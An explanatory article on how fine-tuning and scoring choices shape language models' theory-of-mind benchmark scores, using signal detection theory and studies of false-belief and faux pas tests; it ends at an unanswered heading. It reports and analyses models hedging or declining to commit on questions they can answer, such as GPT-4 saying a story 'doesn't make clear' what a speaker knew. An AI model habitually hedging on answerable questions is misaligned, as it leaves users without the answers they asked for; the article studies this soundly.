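# How a model's response habits affect theory-of-mind scores before and after fine-tuning

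## What does a theory-of-mind test measure in a language model?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer an agent's beliefs, intentions and knowledge and to use them to explain or predict its behavior. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 (Leslie, 1994). Psychologists have since written dozens of tests of this ability, most of them for children.

Researchers now give the same tests, and new ones modeled on them, to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models as tutors, coaches and companions, roles in which it matters whether a model can work out what a person knows or wants. After the initial training, developers train a model further, or fine-tune it, to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers all kinds of questions,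 including those about people's minds, so a theory-of-mind score depends on how the model tends to answer as well as on what it can infer.

### A false-belief story

In the best-known test, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for the chocolate. The right answer to this belief question is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks a reality question, where the chocolate is now, to check that the respondent followed the story. The right answer is the box. The typical mistake is to answer "the box" to both questions. Four-year-olds tend to get the belief question right and younger children tend to make the mistake, according to Bloom and German's (2000) review, *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*.

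Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the chocolate where it was, a child could correctly predict where Sally would look just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what Sally believes.

Even so, Bloom and German argue, passing takes more than theory of mind. The child must follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that "where will Sally look" does not mean "where should Sally look". When experimenters simplified the question or added a memory aid, three-year-olds often passed. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. A wrong answer can therefore come from the task's other demands. Bloom and German still regard a right answer as informative, at least in a two-year-old or a chimpanzee.

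A right answer is weaker evidence of theory of mind when it comes from a language model, since the model's training text probably contains many retellings of the Sally and Anne story. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that three chat models scored at ceiling on the standard story, both with the original names and objects and with new ones. The two GPT models did poorly on altered versions, such as one with a transparent container. But human participants also failed half of the alterations, so it is unclear what the models' failures show.

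### The tests that matter later

A second-order false-belief question concerns a belief about a belief, such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" *The autistic child's theory of mind* describes a group of autistic children who could attribute first-order beliefs but were severely impaired at attributing second-order ones.

In a faux pas test, a character says something hurtful without knowing a key fact. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The decisive question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to this type of question is always no, although the story never states it. GPT-4 lost marks here mostly by answering that the story did not give enough information to tell.

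Strange stories contain a remark that is not literally true, and the respondent has to explain it. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes one in which a mother brings her daughter a favorite dish, gets no thanks and says, "That's what I call politeness!" The experimenter asks whether the remark was true and why the mother made it. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, markers gave each answer zero, one or two points, depending on how fully it explained the remark and whether it did so in terms of mental states.

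Three benchmarks, fixed sets of items with known answers, recur in the research on fine-tuning. One is MoToMQA, from *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026). It consists of seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Ten statements concern mental states at orders two to six. The other ten concern social facts from the story and contain two to six propositions, to match those orders. The factual statements are a control, because a model that also fails them may simply have lost track of the story or of a long sentence.

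HI-ToM (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) consists of longer, machine-generated stories in which five characters move an object between containers, leave the room and sometimes lie to each other about where it is. Each story has five multiple-choice questions, from order zero (where is the pear really?) to order four, with each order adding one more "thinks". The two benchmarks number the orders differently, so the fourth order in HI-ToM corresponds to the fifth in MoToMQA.

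*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In the standard example, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it off the shelf and walks to the cashier. The test questions are whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The first question is directly about a mental state. The other two require the respondent to apply that mental state without a hint to do so, and many models that answer the first correctly get them wrong.

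### What each stage of training does

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a great deal of text to adjust a model's parameters, or internal numbers, so that each next token (a word or part of a word) becomes more probable. The resulting base model continues text. It often follows a question with an answer, but it can also follow it with another question, as in a list of exam items. Fortune (2022) gave the example that OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing more phrases of the same kind. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out that predicting the next word is very different from doing what a user wants. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that users could still get GPT-3 to perform tasks, but only with carefully engineered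 prompts.

Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI collected such pairs from human labelers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. After this stage the model still predicts text, but of a narrower kind, in which a reply is the probable continuation of a request.

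In preference training, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model towards outputs with a high predicted rank. This strengthens whatever qualities the raters favor, which can include thoroughness, politeness or caution as well as correctness.

Safety training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. It can also discourage the model from asserting that it is conscious or has emotions. Developers often combine it with the other two stages, using the same kinds of demonstrations and rankings. From here on, a tuned model is a base model that has gone through some mixture of these stages, so tuned models can differ a good deal in how readily they refuse or hedge.

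### One item from prompt to score

In one test item, the model must judge whether Mary is likely to be aware of the moldy chips. The correct answer is no. The model's score on this item depends on several testing choices and several of the model's habits.

The researcher first chooses the wording, which can affect whether a model answers or hedges. "Is Mary likely to be aware" is a question about probability, whereas "Does Mary know" calls for a definite answer. A model with a high commitment threshold, meaning that it needs a lot of evidence before it states a conclusion about someone's mind, may answer the first question and hedge on the second. The order of the options can also matter. When Street and colleagues put "true" before "false", the base model PaLM chose "true" for 73.2 percent of the MoToMQA statements, compared with 47.1 percent when they reversed the order. GPT-4 showed no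 such effect. LaMDA answered "true" to every statement and scored exactly 50 percent, because half of the statements are true.

The chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, can also affect the score. Tuned models learn from conversations laid out with these markers, so leaving them out gives the models an unfamiliar kind of text. But a base model may not respond to the markers as a signal to reply, so no format is obviously neutral for comparing the two. A model that mishandles the format can lose marks even if it has all it needs to infer that Mary is unaware.

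The model then produces a probability for every possible next token, and the researcher can use these probabilities in two ways. One is to let the model write. It picks a token, adds it to the text and continues, and the outcome may be "No", a paragraph of reasoning, a refusal or a second question about Pringles. The other is log-probability scoring, in which the researcher supplies the candidate answers and checks which one the model finds more probable. Street and colleagues added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for the three forms of "false", and computed

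P(true) = p(true forms) / [p(true forms) + p(false forms)]

They counted the answer as "true" if this share exceeded one half.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose, as an invented example, that after the question about Mary a model gives "No" a probability of 0.02, "Yes" 0.01, and "It", the start of "It is unclear", 0.60. If the model writes its own answer, it will most likely hedge. Log-probability scoring compares only "Yes" and "No", so the share of "No" is 0.02 / 0.03, or two thirds, and the item counts as correct. The score doesn't show the hedge, and it wouldn't show a refusal either. The engagement rate, the share of items on which the model gives an answer that can be scored, is therefore always 100 percent under this method.

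If the model writes its answer, a person or program has to extract a verdict from the text. In a long answer, reasoning that mentions both options can cause a keyword search to return the wrong verdict, and a length limit can cut the reply off before the verdict appears. Strachan and colleagues capped the LLaMA2 models' replies at 512 new tokens. When these models only repeated the question, they regenerated the reply until they had an answer to score. Regenerating replies is reasonable if the aim is to study inference, but the score then leaves out a habit that ordinary users would encounter.

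When marking the faux pas question, Strachan and colleagues gave one point for "no" and zero for anything else, so a hedge scored zero, like a wrong answer. On irony, they were more lenient with contradictory replies such as "Yes, they did not believe that", judging them by the explanation rather than the first word. A keyword search would have marked the same reply wrong. To mark free answers automatically, *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) compared each answer by numerical similarity with two reference answers, one limited to what the character knows and one that includes everything in the conversation. Nonsense, such as a string of names, could be more similar to the correct reference, so *FANTOM* also required overlap in wording. This second measure tends to penalize long answers, since every word absent from the reference lowers the score.

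Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems but reintroduce the problem of option order. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore shuffled the options five times for most models in *ToMBench* and took the most frequent choice. Scoring rules that combine questions can also magnify the effect of a single failure. He and colleagues report joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answers all lower-order questions about the same story correctly. A model that declines to answer the simple question of where the pear is therefore gets no credit for any higher-order question about that story.

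Published results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest how much the scoring method can affect a score. On SimpleToM's awareness questions, Gu and colleagues report around 88 percent from generated answers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports 99.4 percent from ranking the candidate answers by log-probability. The prompts may also differ, so the scoring method may not account for all eleven points.

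### Capability and disposition

A model's capability is what it can do under conditions that suit it, while its disposition is what it tends to do when prompted, such as refuse, hedge, agree or answer at length. Suppose one model cannot work out whether Mary knows about the mold, and another can but habitually replies that the story doesn't make it clear. A strict marking rule gives both models zero, although they differ in capability.

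The usual way to separate a model's capability from its default performance is to change the test conditions and check whether the score changes. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted what a story's character would do next in only 28.9 percent of cases, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. After a reminder of the character's mental state, it reached 63.2 percent. The model could evidently do better than its default score suggested. But the reminder also pointed it to the information it had failed to use, and Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery does not prove that the model already had all the required knowledge. Help can also improve one score while lowering another. A solved example about the same story raised the behavior score to 66.0 percent but lowered the score for judging whether the behavior was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.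 A claim about capability therefore has to specify the help the model received.

Fine-tuning can change both a model's ability to infer what someone believes and the response habits that turn that inference into a graded answer, and a single percentage score does not separate the two. This problem became pressing in 2026, when Kim, Street and colleagues concluded in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* that safety fine-tuning suppresses a model's claims about minds without disrupting its theory of mind, partly because benchmark scores barely changed. A stable score could mean that the ability and the habits both stayed the same, or that both changed and the effects offset each other.

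## How can a score stay the same while the ability changes?

To earn a mark, a model must give an answer that someone can score, and the answer must be right. Fine-tuning can change how often each of these happens. If the marker counts every refusal, hedge and garbled reply as wrong, then

score = engagement rate × accuracy when answering

Suppose a hypothetical model is asked 1,000 questions about what story characters know. Before fine-tuning, it answers 700 and gets 630 right, so its engagement rate is 0.70, its accuracy when answering is 0.90 and its score is 0.63. After fine-tuning, it answers 900 and again gets 630 right. Its engagement rate has risen to 0.90 and its accuracy when answering has fallen to 0.70, but its score, the product of the two, is still 0.63.

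The score can also change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of its answers right both before and after safety training, but the training makes it decline many questions about people's private thoughts. If its engagement rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60, its score drops from 0.81 to 0.54.

Two models can have similar scores even if one declines to answer far more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that each have one right answer. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent. But o4-mini declined only 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong. Of the questions they answered, o4-mini therefore got about 24 percent right and gpt-5-thinking-mini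 about 46 percent.

The second model doesn't necessarily know twice as much, because it gave slightly fewer right answers in total and its advantage comes from skipping questions it would have got wrong. Accuracy on answered questions depends on which questions a model skips, so it isn't a pure measure of ability either.

The invented model may have lost no ability. It may still get the original 630 questions right, but now also attempt 200 hard ones and get them all wrong. This is possible with open questions but unlikely with true-or-false questions, because blind guessing would get about 100 of the 200 right and raise the score to 0.73. Comparing accuracy on the questions the model answered both times would help show whether it lost ability or only attempted more hard questions.

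### Sensitivity and the commitment threshold

The engagement rate covers replies that contain no verdict. A model's habits can also bias the verdicts it does give, and signal detection theory can measure this. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of cases apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of juries. Instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt affect jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

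A theory-of-mind test might use stories in which a speaker makes a hurtful remark, knowing a key fact in some stories but not in others. For each story, the model has some evidence that the speaker did not know the fact, and it answers "did not know" if that evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence varies from story to story, forming one bell curve for stories in which the speaker knew and another, overlapping curve for stories in which the speaker did not. A "did not know" answer is a hit if the speaker did not know the fact and a false alarm if the speaker did.

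Two numbers describe the model's behavior. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of stories. A positive c means the model requires more evidence than a neutral judge would before it answers "did not know", so c measures the commitment threshold.

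Suppose that d′ is 2, which places each peak one standard deviation from the midpoint. If c is 0, the threshold lies at the midpoint, and the model detects 84 percent of the ignorant speakers and wrongly calls 16 percent of the others ignorant. If fine-tuning makes the model more cautious and moves c to 1, the threshold lies at the peak for ignorant speakers. The model now detects only 50 percent of them and wrongly calls 2 percent of the others ignorant, although it can tell the stories apart as well as before.

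How much the score falls depends on what share of the speakers in the test were ignorant. If all of them were, the score is the hit rate, which drops from 84 to 50 percent. If half were, the score is the average of the hit rate and the share of knowing speakers whom the model judges correctly, and it drops from 84 to 74 percent. The table adds three more invented models.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Score if all speakers were ignorant | Score if half were |
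|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| d′ = 2, c = 1 | 50% | 2% | 50% | 74% |
| d′ = 1, c = −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 84% | 67% |
| d′ = 1.28, c = 0 | 74% | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| d′ = 0, always "did not know" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The third model is half as sensitive as the first but commits to an answer more readily, so the two score the same on the one-sided test. The last model can't tell the stories apart at all, yet it gets a perfect score on that test. The faux pas question in the study by Strachan and colleagues is one-sided in the same way, which affects how to interpret GPT-4's low score and LLaMA2's high one.

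A balanced test catches both of these cases, but models with different sensitivities can still get the same score. The second and fourth models both score 74 percent, although their sensitivities are 2 and 1.28. Their hit and false-alarm rates would show the difference. Stanislaw and Todorov include the hit rate and the percentage of correct answers among the many measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

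Even d′ is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined how well language models' confidence separates their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and found that the widths differed in every model. On a measure that equals 1 when the widths are the same, a base model scored 0.77 to 0.87 and instruction-tuned models scored 0.52 to 0.63. A d′ calculated from a single pair of rates could therefore differ between a base model and a tuned model just because their thresholds differ.

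If a respondent rates each case instead of answering yes or no, a researcher can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible threshold and plot one against the other. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and it doesn't depend on where the respondent would have set the threshold. For a language model, the rating can be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

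Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method on six base models and their tuned versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and both versions of each model received the same plain prompt. Tuning lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. On a second task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, tuning instead corrected the answers of several base models that had done badly. Neither task concerns mental states, but the results show that tuning can raise or lower sensitivity.

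Much of this would not have shown up in a percentage score. In 23 of 36 conditions of the authorship task, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. On a balanced test, a model that does this scores between 45 and 55 percent no matter how well its graded preferences separate the texts.

The threshold also seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) covers yes-or-no questions about whether to take an action, such as using a tool. With reasoning switched off, 18 of 21 models answered "Yes" less often than the task's rule warranted, and nearly all of those tested remained cautious when the researchers rephrased the question. Models that accepted more actions on one type of question also tended to do so on others.

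Part of this apparent caution can be a preference for the word "No". The researchers therefore also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means going ahead. For four of the 16 models tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for most of the caution, while the other twelve stayed cautious without it. A theory-of-mind test that uses only one wording could also confuse caution with a preference for a word.

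### Why tuning pushes in both directions

Instruction tuning tends to raise the engagement rate, but preference and safety training can lower it again by rewarding refusals and qualified answers, so the net effect is hard to predict.

A hypothetical model's accuracy on the questions it answers is 0.90 at every stage of training. Its engagement rate is 0.70 as a base model, 0.90 after instruction tuning and 0.80 after safety training, so its scores are 0.63, 0.81 and 0.72. A researcher who compares the first and last versions finds that tuning raised the score by nine points. One who compares the last two finds that safety training lowered it by nine points. Neither difference reflects a change in how well the model infers what people think.

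Developers also have reasons to make models either more or less willing to commit to an answer. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and OpenAI says this encourages developers to build models that guess. But in its own guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI prefers an expression of uncertainty to a confident error.

More frequent abstention can be a sign of greater ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, two models designed to spend longer thinking, attempted fewer questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They may have abstained more because reasoning helped them recognize what they didn't know.

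Models also have a threshold for refusing requests, and it can move without further training. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the formulas above to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. It found that system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, affected how readily models refused more than how well they separated unsafe requests from safe ones. Two labs that test the same tuned model with different system prompts could therefore measure different engagement rates.

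Tuning may also affect how a model reads a story. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, discuss an item about a hard drive that contains audio files but, "confusingly", is labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The benchmark's correct answer is that she believes her boss, but a cooperative reader may take "confusingly" as a hint that someone in the story will be confused. Hu and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning for helpfulness could strengthen this reading and so lower the score. The item alone can't show whether a model that fails it was misled by the wording or couldn't work out the engineer's belief.

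### Floors and ceilings

A score can also stay almost the same because it is already near the maximum. Suppose a model with no bias takes a balanced test of 140 true-or-false statements, the length of MoToMQA. A fall in its d′ from 3 to 1 lowers its score by about 34 marks. The same size of fall from 6 to 4 lowers it by only three marks, from 99.9 to 97.7 percent. Several chat models already score at ceiling on the standard Sally and Anne story, so that story could reveal only a very large loss of ability.

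Scores still have a ceiling when researchers switch from percentages to d′. When a model orders all or nearly all cases correctly, researchers can no longer tell from the data how far apart the two curves are, and the highest d′ they can estimate depends on the number of items. In Laubrock's study, the maximum was 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748 pairs, and differences near the maximum were compressed. An equivalence test is of little use near the ceiling, because two scores there will be close together even if the ability changed.

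Harder questions would leave more room for scores to rise, but they can also test other abilities. Hu and colleagues point out that the items strong models still get wrong tend to be longer, involve more characters or require physical reasoning. A model that fails to realize that someone can see through a transparent bag may misunderstand transparency rather than beliefs.

At the other end of the scale, a response habit can keep even a quite sensitive model's score near chance, where it can't fall much further. A model with a d′ of 2 and a c of 3 almost never answers "did not know", and it scores 51 percent on the balanced test. If it lost all its sensitivity but kept the habit, it would score 50 percent. LaMDA, which answered "true" to every MoToMQA statement, could likewise have become much better or worse at following the stories without any change in its score, as long as it kept answering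 "true".

The choice of method can also lower a model's score to chance. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked base models which of two sentences was more grammatical. Models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored about 50 percent at every size tested. Comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences generally produced higher scores. A researcher who relied on the question alone would have found no difference in score between the small and large models in these families, and could not have told whether their ability differed.

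### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists faced a similar problem long before language models. Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, the knowledge behind an ability, and performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates this with English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday". They know how to conjugate the verb, so the slip has some other cause, whereas they fail to understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

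Changing the test can help tell such cases apart. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor motor control. To test babies without relying on fine motor control, psychologists showed them objects that either rested on a surface or seemed to float. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

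A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity.

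Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. In one of his examples, an image classifier that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle". No person would do this spontaneously, but when people had to choose among labels from that list, they agreed with such classifications more often than chance would predict. Multiple-choice theory-of-mind questions restrict a model in the same way if they offer no option like "the story doesn't say".

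Hu and Frank studied these constraints in language models. They call them auxiliary task demands, meaning challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. In an arithmetic test, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, measuring each of four abilities with a more demanding and a less demanding method.

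For analogies and for trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer, the researchers compared written answers with a choice between given options. For word prediction and grammar, they compared explicit questions with direct measurements of probabilities. The less demanding methods generally produced higher scores, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. This link between model size and the gap was statistically significant for every ability except the one tested with trick questions. In one model they followed through pretraining, the less demanding methods also showed ability earlier.

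The four abilities did not include theory of mind, and none of the models was tuned. The findings still matter for comparisons before and after fine-tuning because instruction tuning teaches models, among other things, how to handle explicit questions. If tuning makes the question format easier to handle, the score can rise even though the model is no better at working out what Sally believes.

Less demanding tests have weaknesses too. Hu and Frank note that the researcher has to write the answer options, which can introduce artifacts. They also note that another group found models did better when the models wrote their own answers. That group used deliberately difficult wrong options, which may explain the discrepancy.

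The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an ability because it got the answers right. Hu and colleagues compare this with a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing answer, so its score rises although it never learns to multiply. Similarly, a language model might correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Hu and colleagues care most about whether the model infers mental states from behavior by the same kind of computation as people do. On this view, fine-tuning could replace the ability with another way of producing the same answers, and the score would not change.

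One way to look for this is to pose the same problem in different forms. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were also often inconsistent with the mental states it attributed to them. They conclude that the model's social proficiency does not come from a theory of mind. That conclusion depends on defining theory of mind as a coherent model of how mental states cause behavior, rather than as success on the first task. The result applies to GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

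### Does an ability count if it never shows?

Some people would reject the search for a hidden ability altogether. For example, a tutoring model might be able to work out in laboratory tests that a student has confused speed with acceleration, but reply in every real lesson that it can't know what the student is thinking. The student would get no benefit from the inference. We would hardly call a person who behaved like this for years good at reading others, whatever they scored on a multiple-choice test.

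This objection is stronger for theory of mind than for arithmetic, because people usually infer mental states without being asked. They even attribute goals and emotions to simple shapes moving on a screen. Hu and colleagues observe that language models often need a cue, and they describe spontaneous theory of mind as a desirable feature of socially capable systems. Noticing that someone's beliefs matter in a situation may be a large part of the skill, and a model doesn't have to notice this when a test question asks about those beliefs.

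The commitment threshold may also be part of the skill. Social evidence is rarely conclusive, and someone who waits for proof that a friend is upset will usually be too late. According to signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is and how harmful each kind of error would be. Always setting it too high is an error in judging the situation, so it seems arbitrary to subtract a model's threshold as mere bias.

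With enough examples, hints or internal measurements, a researcher may find traces of almost any ability in a model. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell human texts from AI texts. The probes did this well even when the model itself answered poorly, but classifiers that only counted words in the texts did as well or better. Extracting information from a model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model can use that information.

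These are good reasons not to equate a favorable test result with social skill, but weaker reasons to stop separating ability from habit, because the two call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality-control inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold for calling an item faulty changes, and remedies aimed at the threshold would fail if the inspectors were actually getting worse at seeing faults.

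In Laubrock's study of language models, changing one sentence in the prompt to say that 80 percent of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20 percent, also moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. A better prompt might solve the tutor's problem if the problem is its threshold, but if the tutor can't detect the student's confusion at all, that prompt would only make it guess more often.

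The right standard depends on the claim. Hu and colleagues accept that a model meant for users it could harm should show its abilities under the most difficult conditions, whereas a scientific test should isolate the ability as far as possible. A claim that fine-tuning left a model's theory of mind intact is about ability, so evidence from a forced choice or a helpful prompt can support it. The same evidence doesn't show that the tuned model will detect or mention a student's confusion as often as before.

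## What do refusal, hedging and long answers do to the score?

Response habits had an unusually visible effect in the study by Strachan and colleagues. The experiments date from 2023, so the models are long outdated, but the follow-up tests are still a good example of how to find out why a model scored high or low.

The main comparison involved GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. Each model took five tests: false belief, irony, faux pas, strange stories and hinting, which requires working out what someone is indirectly asking for. The researchers ran each test 15 times per model, starting a new chat each time so that the model couldn't draw on its earlier answers. Of the 1,907 human participants, 250 took one of these five tests and the rest took part in the follow-up experiments.

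People and models all scored at ceiling on false belief. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hinting and strange stories, but clearly worse on faux pas. GPT-3.5 got almost every faux pas question wrong. Llama 2 did worse than people on irony, hinting and strange stories but beat them on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one run.

The faux pas score depended on a single question per story, such as whether Lisa knew that Jill's curtains were new. Both GPT models recognized that Lisa's remark would hurt Jill, and sometimes explained why. But they usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

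### Asking which is more likely

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the GPT models' low scores. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might generate both possibilities, that the speaker knew and that the speaker didn't, but be unable to tell which was more likely. Or they might judge that the speaker probably didn't know but require more certainty before committing to that answer. The researchers call this last explanation hyperconservatism.

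To find out which was right, they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, instead of simply asking whether the speaker knew. A model that couldn't infer the speaker's ignorance should still fail, and one that couldn't rank the possibilities should call them equally likely. GPT-4 answered correctly every time across 15 sessions of 15 stories. GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal, although it needed a follow-up question for about 3 percent of items and failed to recognize the faux pas in about 9 percent.

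GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded test fits the idea of a high threshold, but the speaker was ignorant in every story, so a model that always chose "didn't know" would have done just as well. The models' explanations were not very reassuring either, since Strachan and colleagues found that the most common kind was circular. One example was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the remark without realizing it. The models rarely reasoned about what the speaker would have done if she had known.

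### Stories in which the speaker did know

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer suspected that GPT-4 was biased towards saying "yes". The researchers replied that almost none of its errors were "yes" answers, but they agreed that a habit of attributing ignorance could explain the good scores. They therefore designed another experiment, the belief likelihood test.

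It used six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward at school and wrote poetry, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas version, she mentions an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't come. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the knowledge-implied version, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry. In every version, the question is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class.

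Each model answered all 18 versions 15 times, each time in a separate chat, and each of 900 people answered one version. Respondents who use the information in the story should choose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often for the knowledge-implied version than for the neutral one. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did both. Llama 2 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version, but its answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied versions did not differ significantly.

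Respondents could also reply that they were unsure. The table shows how often they did.

| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 was reasonably unsure in most cases, because the story gave no evidence for an answer. But it also declined to choose in 17 of 90 responses to the knowledge-implied versions, while none of the 298 people who read those versions did. GPT-4 seems to have needed more evidence than people did, even when the question asked only which possibility was more likely.

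Llama 2's perfect score on the original test looks much less impressive because the correct answer there was always that the speaker didn't know. Llama 2 didn't adjust when a story suggested otherwise. In signal detection terms, it had a low threshold for answering "didn't know". It also reported in every case that someone had said something they shouldn't have, even in neutral versions such as the one where Amanda only asked about the bar. People reported this for 19 percent of the neutral versions and GPT-4 for 15 percent.

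The evidence against Llama 2 has limits. The model did react to the faux pas endings, so bias alone doesn't explain its answers. The researchers found no difference between its answers to the other two versions, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The Bayes factor was 0.56, which means the data were only about 1.8 times as probable if Llama 2 treated the two versions alike as if it didn't.

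### Was GPT-4 wrong to hedge?

Another reviewer agreed with GPT-4 that the answer to one question was unclear. In a story from the original manuscript, Uncle Tom makes clear that he doesn't like apple pie, and the question was whether he knew that his hosts' pie was apple. The reviewer thought he might have known and assumed that his hosts remembered his dislike. Something similar had happened to someone close to the reviewer, with banana cake.

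The researchers found that only 78 percent of people had given the expected answer to the apple pie story, the second-lowest share for any story. A strict marker would therefore penalize a defensible reading of it. In the published article, they replaced it with the story about the curtains, on which 92 percent of people agreed. But GPT-4 hedged on the curtains as well, so ambiguous stories can't fully explain why it did worse than people.

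People's response habits can lower their scores too. Under the test's original rules, a respondent passes a story only by answering all four questions about it correctly, including whether someone said something they shouldn't have. Human scores fell significantly under these rules. Some participants answered that the speaker had done nothing wrong because he didn't know, which shows that they understood the story but took the question to be about blame. Scoring only the question about the speaker's knowledge kept this habit from affecting human scores, but GPT-4 still lost points for hedging. The ranking was the same under both scoring methods, with Llama 2 above people and both GPT models below them.

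The reviewer who worried about bias also doubted that caution explained the faux pas results, because GPT-4 had no trouble with hints, which similarly require the listener to go beyond what the speaker said. Strachan and colleagues answered that the hinting test invites speculation, whereas the faux pas question requires the respondent to commit to a conclusion. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. If it is right, a model's threshold for committing to an answer varies between questions about minds. GPT-3.5's results also suggest this, since it nearly always hedged on the original faux pas question but never did in the belief likelihood test.

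### Did tuning make GPT-4 cautious?
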